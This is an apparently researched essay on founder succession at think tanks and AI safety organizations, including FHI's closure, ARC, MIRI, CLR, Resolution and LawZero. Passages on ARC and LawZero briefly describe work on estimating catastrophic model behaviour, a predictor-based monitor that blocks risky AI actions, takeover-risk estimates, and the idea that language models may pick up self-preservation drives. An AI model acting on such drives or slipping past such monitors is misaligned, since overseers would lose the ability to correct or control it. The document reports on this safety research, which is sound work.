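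Hudson fits this theory poorly. Kahn published opposing views and seems to have cared more about unconventional thinking than about one cause, so he should have been easier to replace than Brown or Lovins. Yet Hudson came closer to ruin after his death than Worldwatch or the Rocky Mountain Institute did after their founders handed over control. The suddenness of his death and the state of Hudson's finances explain this better than ideology does.

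Hudson also made the kind of major change that Kim and Kim found less likely at start-ups that had lost a founder. Within a few years it moved to another state and shifted much of its research to domestic policy. Necessity may explain the difference, because the institute could no longer afford its old home and the Indianapolis donors offered it a way to continue. Its crisis came straight after its founder's death, which fits Gouldner and Grusky's theory of disruption, but the money trouble had started earlier.

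At Worldwatch, an insider, Flavin, took over and the founder kept a role, the combination that did best in the Bridgespan study. Flavin easily passed the study's test of success, lasting more than three years, but the institute eventually closed. At the Rocky Mountain Institute, the founder also stayed, but the successor came from the board, not the staff.

The two environmental institutes that found successors support the idea that a strong mission can make a founder easier to replace if other people share it. Flavin had spent his career on the same problems as Brown, and Creyts had admired his institute's work since he was a student. But as more people took up the cause, environmental donors had more organizations to choose from, and the founder's institute had to keep persuading them that it was still the best one.

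## The Future of Humanity Institute, which closed with its founder in charge

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. Nick Bostrom had been its director for all of its 19 years. Donors remained interested in it to the end, and a large part of its biggest grant was still unspent.

Most of the evidence about the closure comes from people who liked the institute. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who joined in January 2006 and stayed until the end, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Tom Ough, a journalist who had visited in the 2010s, interviewed Bostrom and many former staff for *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, whose account of the closure is mostly missing. Chris Timpson, who became the Faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered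 Ough's detailed questions with a short statement it had already released.

### A small grant and a sheltered staff

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty when he heard that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it paid for a few people to work with Bostrom for three years.

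At first the institute had to operate much like other academic groups. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on some less relevant projects to pay the bills. Sandberg recalls that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognize, and they produced 40 journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007. The Oxford Martin School, which distributed Martin's money, supplied 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016. Most of the rest came from private donors and from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted research on risks to its industry.

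Bostrom tried to protect his staff from the usual demands of university life. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. He protected his own time even more carefully. He worked into the small hours, and Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts over five years, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. The institute depended on him for its research direction and much of its appeal to donors and recruits, but by all accounts he spent little time on relations with the Faculty, which controlled the institute's budget and appointments.

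### Growth after *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival. Its chapter on artificial intelligence grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and much larger grants followed. The European Research Council awarded €2 million. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant came from the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, and was about ten times what the Martin School had given in its first round of funding, from 2006 to 2012.

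The political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a team on AI governance in 2017. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt started the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Bostrom continued to direct both the research and the organization, whereas the Rocky Mountain Institute had handed its management to someone else before it grew large. Sandberg concedes that an informal structure cannot last beyond a certain size, and that the institute "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure gracefully.

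### The quarrel with the Faculty of Philosophy

The new money also made the institute an odder fit in its faculty. It grew larger than the faculty itself and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Because their grants came with few conditions, the institute's researchers had less reason to meet both standards.

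They also disagreed about hiring. Bostrom thought the Faculty expected to appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace them with another ancient philosophy teacher forty years later, whereas he wanted to change subjects quickly. According to Sandberg, the institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. These habits make sense for a department that has to teach the same subjects every year, but they were very badly suited to an institute that had moved from human enhancement to AI within a decade.

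Administrators at the institute once counted 308 emails that they had to read or write before they could use a small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, ran a forecasting project on COVID-19 and found a donor willing to fund its expansion to the whole world. The university could not easily accept the money, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

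The institute caused some of the friction itself. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They also forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, which left the Faculty paying the monthly bill, according to Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. These are petty offences, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the institute's administration in its earlier years, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". His criticism is more persuasive than most because he had worked there and had little to gain by defending the Faculty.

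Several former staff said relations got worse after Timpson arrived in 2018. The £13.3 million grant and the Research Scholars Programme date from the same year, so the strain of managing a much bigger institute could explain the change at least as well as a new chair.

### The freeze and a resignation

According to Sandberg, the Faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Staff believed the freeze was meant to stifle the institute. Sandberg also mentions a less hostile reason, that the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the appointments.

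A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute that relies on short contracts. Bostrom usually hired people for two or three years, because the university made dismissal almost impossible, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% of them received an offer to stay longer. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts of three years or less when hiring stopped, only about 12 would have been left three years later. Some had in fact been there much longer, and the Faculty occasionally allowed an appointment, but by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

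At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. A donor can pressure a founder's board by threatening to stop giving, but Oxford stood to lose little if one donor stopped funding one institute. Dafoe's team, by then the largest in the institute, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions.

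Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who communicated too little with staff. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had hurt the institute. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered it well meant but told Ough that it had "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter may have caused that delay, but the freeze had begun several months before Cotton-Barratt wrote it.

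Singh, who had sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. The institute had therefore depended heavily on her as well as on its founder, and her departure slowed its daily work more than most changes of director would.

### Seven months without a director

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In the email he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He published the apology after learning that a critic, Émile Torres, was likely to publish the email. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but added that he was not an expert on whether genes contributed to differences between groups. Some of his own staff disapproved of the apology.

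The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact colleagues or do any work for the institute. Staff asked the university what would happen to them. According to Ough, it refused to discuss this because such matters were for the director, Bostrom. The institute now depended on its founder as a matter of procedure, because nobody else could speak for it. The university is partly to blame, because it could have named an acting director and apparently did not.

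In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology was sincere. He returned to work. A few months later the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. In March 2024 a university computer technician told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps, writing a book, and later said the closure was a relief.

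### Four plans to save it

Senior staff had spent years looking for a solution. One plan was for Bostrom to direct the research while a chief executive took over management. LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, now separates the two jobs in a similar way. The plan would have dealt with most of Cotton-Barratt's complaints, and Ough does not explain why it failed. Presumably, the Faculty would have had to approve a chief executive during a hiring freeze, and that person would then have run an institute whose money the Faculty still controlled. The plan might have worked in 2017, when relations were better.

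They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing and employ their own staff. Ough doesn't say why this plan failed either. A college would have had to take on an institute in open conflict with another part of the university, and after January 2023 the institute's director was also under investigation.

Talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer got further. Staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the talks, but Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion. The physics faculty might also have hesitated for its own reasons, since few of the institute's researchers were physicists.

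The fourth plan was to leave Oxford altogether. Staff hesitated because the university's name had helped them get a hearing for subjects that many people thought absurd. They probably needed that name less by 2021, when governments and AI companies were already taking some of those subjects seriously. Dafoe's team showed that leaving was possible. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, while the institute still had most of its people and could have moved as a group.

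### Competing explanations

Oxford's public explanation was vague. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research, and had decided to close the institute after considering this. Bostrom said the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

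The dates support the university's account of the email's role. At a 2019 brainstorming session on threats to the institute's existence, many staff named some form of administrative trouble. The freeze began the next year, more than two years before the email became public. Someone Oxford had consulted in an earlier review of the institute's position wrote in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that relations were already "highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. The email could still have mattered at the end, by using up seven months and any remaining goodwill.

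The university's claim about capacity is harder to assess. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, also for big-picture thinking about AI, so the faculty could evidently manage some new projects on the subject. But a small lab that follows the rules is easier to manage than a 40-person institute whose staff resent them, so the university may have been telling the truth about this institute.

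Sandberg describes the final years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He also admits that he and his colleagues invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take their messages. Former staff differ about how to divide the blame. One wondered whether the philosophers were jealous. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs of trouble, and that the stubbornness one might want in a philosopher did not suit the head of an institute in a political setting. The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked there until the end, said at the staff's farewell gathering that the closure had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

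One participant in the forum discussion sympathized with Oxford because the institute had blurred the line between research and activism, and cited a paper proposing a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists routinely publish more controversial policy proposals. The reply seems right, and nobody at Oxford is on record objecting to the institute's subject.

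### The institute next door

Ough named one similar body that had survived under the same faculty, the Global Priorities Institute, which studied how people can do the most good. It shared a building and some donors with Bostrom's institute. It started in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Ough described it as less zany and easier for other academics to recognize. Its staff published steadily in philosophy and economics journals, the kind of work the faculty valued.

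The philosopher Hilary Greaves, founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, gave up the post in 2022, and the economist Eva Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to replace her. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited Greaves with creating a community of philosophers and economists and said she wanted to build on it. Greaves remained a professor at Oxford. When Vivalt resigned, Adam Bales was due to become acting director.

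Open Philanthropy supported this institute in February 2023 and later recommended another £2.4 million for its running costs. Some of that money went through Oxford University and some through an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Oxford was still willing to take Open Philanthropy's money for research in the same general area, which suggests that the earlier freeze had more to do with Bostrom's institute than with its subject or its funders.

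However, the Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025, only weeks after Ough's book went to press. Its *History of GPI* gives the date but no reason. The institute had lasted seven years, compared with 19 for Bostrom's. Good relations with the Faculty and two changes of director did not keep it open, so the comparison is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it looked in 2024. It still shows that someone else could run a related institute in the Faculty without a comparable public conflict.

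### How far the founder explains the closure

Only the host institution could have closed the institute this way. An independent nonprofit with the same director, donors and applicants would almost certainly still have been open in May 2024. It might have been badly managed, and the email would have hurt it, but nobody could have stopped it from spending money it already had. The Max Planck Society had similar power over its institute at Starnberg, and decided that institute's future while Jürgen Habermas was still working there.

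Bostrom was much of the reason Oxford wanted to use that power. In the fifteen or so years between the first grant and the freeze, he could have built a good relationship with the Faculty or appointed somebody to do it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg worked at the institute at different times and on different things, and all three thought it had neglected this relationship. Sandberg's account is the strongest evidence because he otherwise blames the bureaucracy.

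Oxford also bears responsibility for the institute's closure, even if the founder was difficult. It could have looked for a new director and kept Bostrom as a professor. The Faculty had more power over Bostrom than most boards have over a founder, but it left him in charge while stopping him from hiring for more than three years.

The conflict with the host was probably the larger cause of the closure, and Bostrom's neglect of that relationship contributed heavily to the conflict. A successor who took over by about 2018 might have prevented it. By 2023 a new director would have inherited a few researchers on expiring contracts and hardly any administrative staff.

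### What outlived the institute

Dafoe's team, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the clearest organizational survivor. It had its own leader and a narrower subject than the rest of the institute, and it left three years before the closure, while it was still growing. Sandberg, who is hardly neutral, calls it a great success. The centre did not need Bostrom or Oxford to keep going. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, a related but older organization, began in 2012 with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its founding executive director.

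The staff went to different organizations but mostly stayed in the field. Jan Leike, who had worked on AI safety at the institute, later helped develop a method of training models using people's judgements of their answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Ord and his former assistant Fin Moorhouse joined Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no ties to the university, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center in Stockholm. Bostrom became principal researcher at a new organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and told Ough that he had had enough of academia.

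People still disagree about the quality of the institute's research. Cremer thinks much of it was poor and may have harmed efforts to understand global risks, because it treated dangers such as AI and pandemics separately and neglected the institutions that produce them. Seth Baum, who works at another institute on catastrophic risk, thinks the Oxford institute's picture of a single AI system taking over the world now looks dated, but he credits Bostrom and his colleagues with backing their public claims with years of serious research.

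Nobody has rebuilt the institute. One former member told Sandberg that copying its structure would be useless, because the institute had depended on a few unusual people and the way they talked to each other. Many of those people still work on the same questions, but at different organizations in several countries.

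## AI safety groups whose founders changed roles, left or returned

Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed, so how it would have done under another director is unknown. Two other AI safety groups have had leaders who did not found them. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, took a government job in 2024 and came back to lead it in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and other people have run it since 2004 while he supplied its defining ideas. Both groups are nonprofits with no host institution.

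### ARC and the team that became METR

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on 27 April 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. He had ARC work on unusually theoretical problems, including how to get an AI system to report something it has worked out but does not show in its output. For example, if a burglar tampers with a security camera, a system that predicts the camera's footage may correctly predict a normal picture even though it has in some sense registered the burglary.

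In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes and began testing the newest AI models, a new kind of work for it, according to Pulse Augur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. Barnes ran the testing team, ARC Evals, largely apart from the theorists, with Christiano as an adviser. In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would become a separate nonprofit, and on 4 December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research.

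METR started with its own leader and a narrower subject than its parent, ARC, as the Centre for the Governance of AI did when it left Oxford. When Christiano left ARC the next year, METR did not have to replace him. On 26 April 2024, METR announced that its president, Emma Abele, would become executive director and Barnes would become head of research. METR's *Beth Barnes* describes her as founder and CEO, which means she later returned to the top post.

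### Two years under Jacob Hilton

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, NIST. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of advanced AI models. This was closer to METR's work than to ARC's. Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who, like Christiano, had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, took over at ARC. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* lists him as executive director.

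In 2025 ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote in the group's *Competing with sampling* that it was making progress "at the fastest pace that I've seen since I first interned in 2022". He gave most of the credit to a new, more specific goal of predicting a neural network's behaviour better than one can by running it on random inputs.

Suppose someone wants to know how often an AI model will do something catastrophic, and the true chance is one in 10¹⁸. Counting catastrophes on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But suppose the researchers understand the model well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. They can then estimate each chance from about a million runs and multiply:

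10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

This takes about three million runs in all. Real networks have far more complicated structure, and the explanation may be as long as the network itself and make no sense to a person, so ARC wants an algorithm to read it.

With n random runs, the expected squared error of the average is the variance of the outputs divided by n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. ARC's researchers believe that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately in the same computing time, without assuming that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. They call this the matching sampling principle.

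The principle gave ARC a way to judge whether its methods were good enough. Neyman wrote that the group had previously had no particular benchmark for this. Without one, a research group has to rely on somebody's judgement, often the founder's. Anyone can check whether a method beats sampling, so the new goal probably made ARC easier to run without Christiano. It also made the work easier to share, as Liebig's apparatus had done in chemistry. Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, wrote in a 2026 post for the group that it could give academics from different fields different types of network to work on.

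By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that estimated the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. It had also solved some related problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix. Trained networks, the kind people use, are harder. In 2025 the group made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which training changed only the second layer. Winer acknowledged that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and wrote that continued failure there would be a "huge red flag".

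Neyman's comparison covers only about three years, and his post also advertised jobs at ARC. A Yale physicist who spent two weeks there in late 2025 offers some outside support. The physicist had found ARC's earlier ideas hard to turn into experiments, but *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) calls the new problems "astonishingly concrete" and compares the management to that of a university computer science laboratory, with regular meetings and published papers. The account is friendly, since the physicist was Winer's guest and enjoyed the stay, but the group it describes did not seem to be waiting for its founder.

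### Was it still Christiano's agenda?

ARC changed its goal under Hilton but kept much of its older thinking. According to Winer, the matching sampling principle comes from earlier ideas at ARC about estimating quantities without proof. He says the belief that any surprising behaviour of a computation must have a structural reason is among the oldest parts of the agenda. The algorithm for random networks uses a method that ARC introduced in an appendix to an earlier paper.

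Christiano also kept contributing. In a post published before he returned, ARC credited him and four other researchers with joint work. The two years under Hilton therefore show that ARC could manage without Christiano as its head, but they are weaker evidence that it could manage without his ideas.

The group was also very small. ARC now lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, Hilton and Winer, and one person in operations. Neyman is not on the list. Another researcher, David Matolcsi, left after working on the agenda and published a series on its obstacles. In a group this size, a researcher's departure can matter as much as a change of director.

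### Why the founder came back

In 2026 Christiano became executive director of ARC again, and Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that he thought ARC's project was the most promising backup plan if the usual alignment methods failed, and he did not present his return as a rescue.

He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. If they did, people might have only months or years to find another approach and would spend much of their attention on immediate threats, so he wanted some of the thinking done in advance. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

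The plan depends on two assumptions. The founder thought it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but he gave less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. If the plan was going to fail, he saw a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because ARC was "now pursuing a specific and falsifiable technical bet". The researchers had settled on that bet while Hilton was in charge, so their work seems to have helped attract the founder back.

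These are Christiano's guesses about his own project. He told a reader that a main argument against it was that existing methods might be good enough in principle, but an AI takeover might still happen because developers applied them badly. If so, his time might have done more good inside government or an AI company.

Christiano's return put authority back in one person. He is ARC's executive director, its president and one of its three board members. He advertised for a chief of staff to run everything except the research direction, including hiring, funding, communication and operations. Bostrom's staff had wanted a chief executive for similar reasons. But a chief of staff works for the director, so Christiano would delegate the work without giving up control.

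ARC may need to prepare for Christiano to leave again. He promised to focus on its research for six months and wrote that he might later return to doing more advising. He was still spending one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. Hilton has already led ARC once, so he is better prepared than most deputies. But an outsider might hesitate to take a post that the founder could want back.

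### Who ran MIRI and who shaped it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed an executive director, and it appointed one the next year.

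| Years | Who ran MIRI | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | Tyler Emerson | Annual conferences began; MIRI moved to California; the investor Peter Thiel became a donor |
| 2009–2012 | Michael Vassar, as president | The conferences continued; a visiting fellows programme began |
| 2011–2015 | Luke Muehlhauser | MIRI sold the conferences and turned from outreach to mathematical research |
| 2015–2023 | Nate Soares | Research on AI safety continued |
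| From 2023 | Malo Bourgon | Public communication became the priority |

Yudkowsky brought MIRI recruits and donors as well as ideas. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a website about reasoning that began with his own essays, and many of MIRI's visiting fellows discovered the institute there. In 2010 he began publishing a long Harry Potter fan fiction, which introduced several of MIRI's larger donors to the institute. An executive director could organize a fundraiser, but would have found it hard to replace the interest that Yudkowsky's writing attracted.

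MIRI's executives still made a difference. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft by two former employees. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. People later credited Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors, neither of which required replacing Yudkowsky as a thinker.

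MIRI tried for a time to follow a different scientist. Ben Goertzel became its director of research in 2007 and led its work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. MIRI gave OpenCog less priority after Emerson left, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

### How MIRI gave up on research as its main hope

MIRI changed its priority in 2023, at about the same time as it changed its chief executive. Soares told MIRI's readers that morale had been low in recent years and that he himself had not seen "many hopeful paths before us". Yudkowsky also despaired openly about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Mathematical research had been MIRI's main work for ten years, and two of its most influential people now doubted that their own efforts would succeed.

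MIRI's staff wanted something new because they had lost hope, but they had other reasons for choosing public communication. Soares wrote that wider awareness of AI had opened new social and political possibilities. The staff had long worried that talking about powerful AI would only encourage people to build it faster. By 2023 many of them thought it was too late for silence to help, and the public was more receptive than they had expected. They made communication and policy their top priority but continued to fund some research. Unlike the Hudson Institute, MIRI was not forced to change by a lack of money, since it had about $20 million in reserve.

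Bourgon began running MIRI on a trial basis in February 2023, and the change became official in June. He had been chief operating officer and had handled much of the daily management for years. Soares became president, stayed on the board and kept a central role in vision and strategy. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, to reflect the influence his views already had. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund his own choices.

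MIRI's board made Yudkowsky its chair, giving him an office that matched the influence he already had. This partly reverses the pattern Max Weber expected, in which authority passes from an exceptional person to an office. Bourgon, who manages the organization, received more power to make decisions but no seat on the board. He reports to a board chaired by the founder, as Wendy Kopp's successors did at Teach For America.

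MIRI's own 2023 announcement showed that it had not outgrown its founder, despite four changes of chief executive after 2004. Its new course came from longstanding leaders who had changed their minds and had enough control to take the institute with them. Under the theory of renewal through succession, one would expect such a change to come from an outsider with fresh ideas.

### When only the director changes his mind

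The director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which tries to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks), changed his mind, but the organization did not change its position. Jesse Clifton stepped down in 2025 after leading CLR for about five years. He was not a founder in the way Christiano was, since the group had more than a decade of research behind it, but his 2019 research agenda had influenced a lot of later work.

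Clifton had come to think that nobody could tell whether trying to reduce s-risks would lower or raise the expected amount of suffering. The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not, so he concluded that he should not lead CLR. He took a part-time job leading animal welfare grants at Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker, and stayed at CLR part-time to help with the handover.

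Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who had both started at CLR as summer fellows, divided Clifton's job. Cook became managing director, and Taylor became interim research director while she decided whether to stay longer. They kept the mission but planned to reconsider how to pursue it, partly because of the doubts Clifton had raised.

MIRI changed course when Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope, whereas CLR kept its priorities and replaced its director. Formal control helps explain the difference, because Soares and Yudkowsky both sat on MIRI's board, while CLR's board disagreed with Clifton. But a board cannot make researchers believe in a project, and CLR's whole conceptual team doubted its priorities at the time, so CLR may have had to replace researchers as well as its director.

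### Geoffrey Irving and the team that left with him

Geoffrey Irving helped to build the research of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, though he did not found it. He started as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he was leaving to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would remain an adviser. He called the institute his favourite job to date, and there was no quarrel like the one between Bostrom and Oxford.

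In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that Irving had since started a nonprofit called Sequent with researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research group. Two weeks later Irving announced a new name, Resolution, because a friend had recently launched a company called Sequent. The nonprofit soon received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution had hardly any record by then, so the funder must have relied heavily on the reputations of Irving and his colleagues.

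The British institute keeps its government funding and its access to ministers and officials without Irving. In August it appointed a new director, Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser who had helped to set it up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete's appointment does not replace Irving's scientific advice. By the time he left, Irving was spending about 80% of his time advising teams across the institute and about 20% on alignment, so his departure affected more than the team that lost people to Resolution.

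Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its research directors will set the direction of their own areas and do their own hiring, but all will report to Irving. This should spread responsibility for ideas, much as having several directors does at a Max Planck institute. Resolution's funding is less secure, because it began with one donor.

### Two years is a short absence

Four organizations are too few to show how often groups survive a leader's departure, especially since all four are still open and well known enough for people to follow their news. The leaders also left by choice and for different reasons, and three of them continued to contribute or advise.

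The ARC case is also too recent to rule out slow damage. When scientists died, the damage among their co-authors took three or four years to show. Christiano was away for about two years and kept collaborating, so ARC may never have run short of his ideas. A longer absence, in which Hilton or another director had to choose the next problem without him, would be a better test.

MIRI has a longer record, but it is still one organization with an unusual founder. Its history shows that a founder can keep shaping an institute for two decades without running it. It remains unclear whether another founder could do the same, or whether MIRI's research would have gone better under someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky.

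## LawZero, Mila and the reliance on Yoshua Bengio

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of AI, has never operated without its founder, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for work that helped create modern AI. He launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers (LawZero, 2025). It began as a project inside Mila, a Quebec AI institute he also founded, which still supports it as an "operating partner".

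Bengio was at first LawZero's only president. He now shares the title with Sam Ramadori, who used to run BrainBox AI, a company that uses AI to make buildings more efficient. LawZero announced Bengio as scientific director and Ramadori as executive director. Ramadori is, at least formally, the founder's equal, unlike the chief of staff Paul Christiano sought for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

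By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff. Ramadori expected 100 within a year and well over 300 later (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). On 16 September Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. LawZero will use the money to enlarge its research team and buy large-scale computing, some of it in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). It also plans to open an office in Berlin.

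### Who directs the research

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to predict what is true without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan. Today's language models learn to imitate human writing, and perhaps human drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI would learn from text that distinguishes "someone claimed x" from "x is true". Its core, the Predictor, would estimate how likely a statement is to be true given all the evidence, and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers. Separate code would use the Predictor to estimate how much an answer, or another AI system's action, would raise the chance of a specified harm, and would block anything too risky.

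Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors that fit the target about equally well. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes them up to a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is hard, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

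They expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 10,000 separate replies to cause mass harm. If each error had a one in 100 chance and all were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the errors might not be independent, since one flaw in how the system interprets distress could cause thousands of them. The theorem does not assume independence, so the number is only an illustration. The researchers have also listed what the system for labelling text must do but have not given an algorithm for it, so many large design decisions remain.

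Several people besides Bengio could make some of them. Nine of the paper's 16 authors are his colleagues at LawZero. The training method builds on earlier work by the second author, Oliver Richardson, on inconsistency in probabilistic models. Richardson and Damiano Fornasiere were the lead authors of a non-technical overview of Scientist AI on LawZero's publications page, with Bengio listed last, the place that usually goes to the senior scientist in AI. Fornasiere was first author and Richardson last on another 2026 paper, about whether language models can detect noise in their own activity.

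LawZero also has two senior research managers. Philippe Beaudoin, senior director of research, is a former Google engineer who co-founded Element AI. Iulian Serban, senior director of research and development, completed a doctorate partly under Bengio and then founded a software company. But LawZero's *Team* page lists no deputy scientific director. LawZero therefore seems to depend on Bengio less for carrying out its agenda than for choosing it, which nobody else has yet had to do.

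### From philanthropists to governments

LawZero's first donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero had raised US$30 million by its launch, and more than US$35 million after a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero had no product and almost no track record, so these first donors must have relied heavily on Bengio's reputation.

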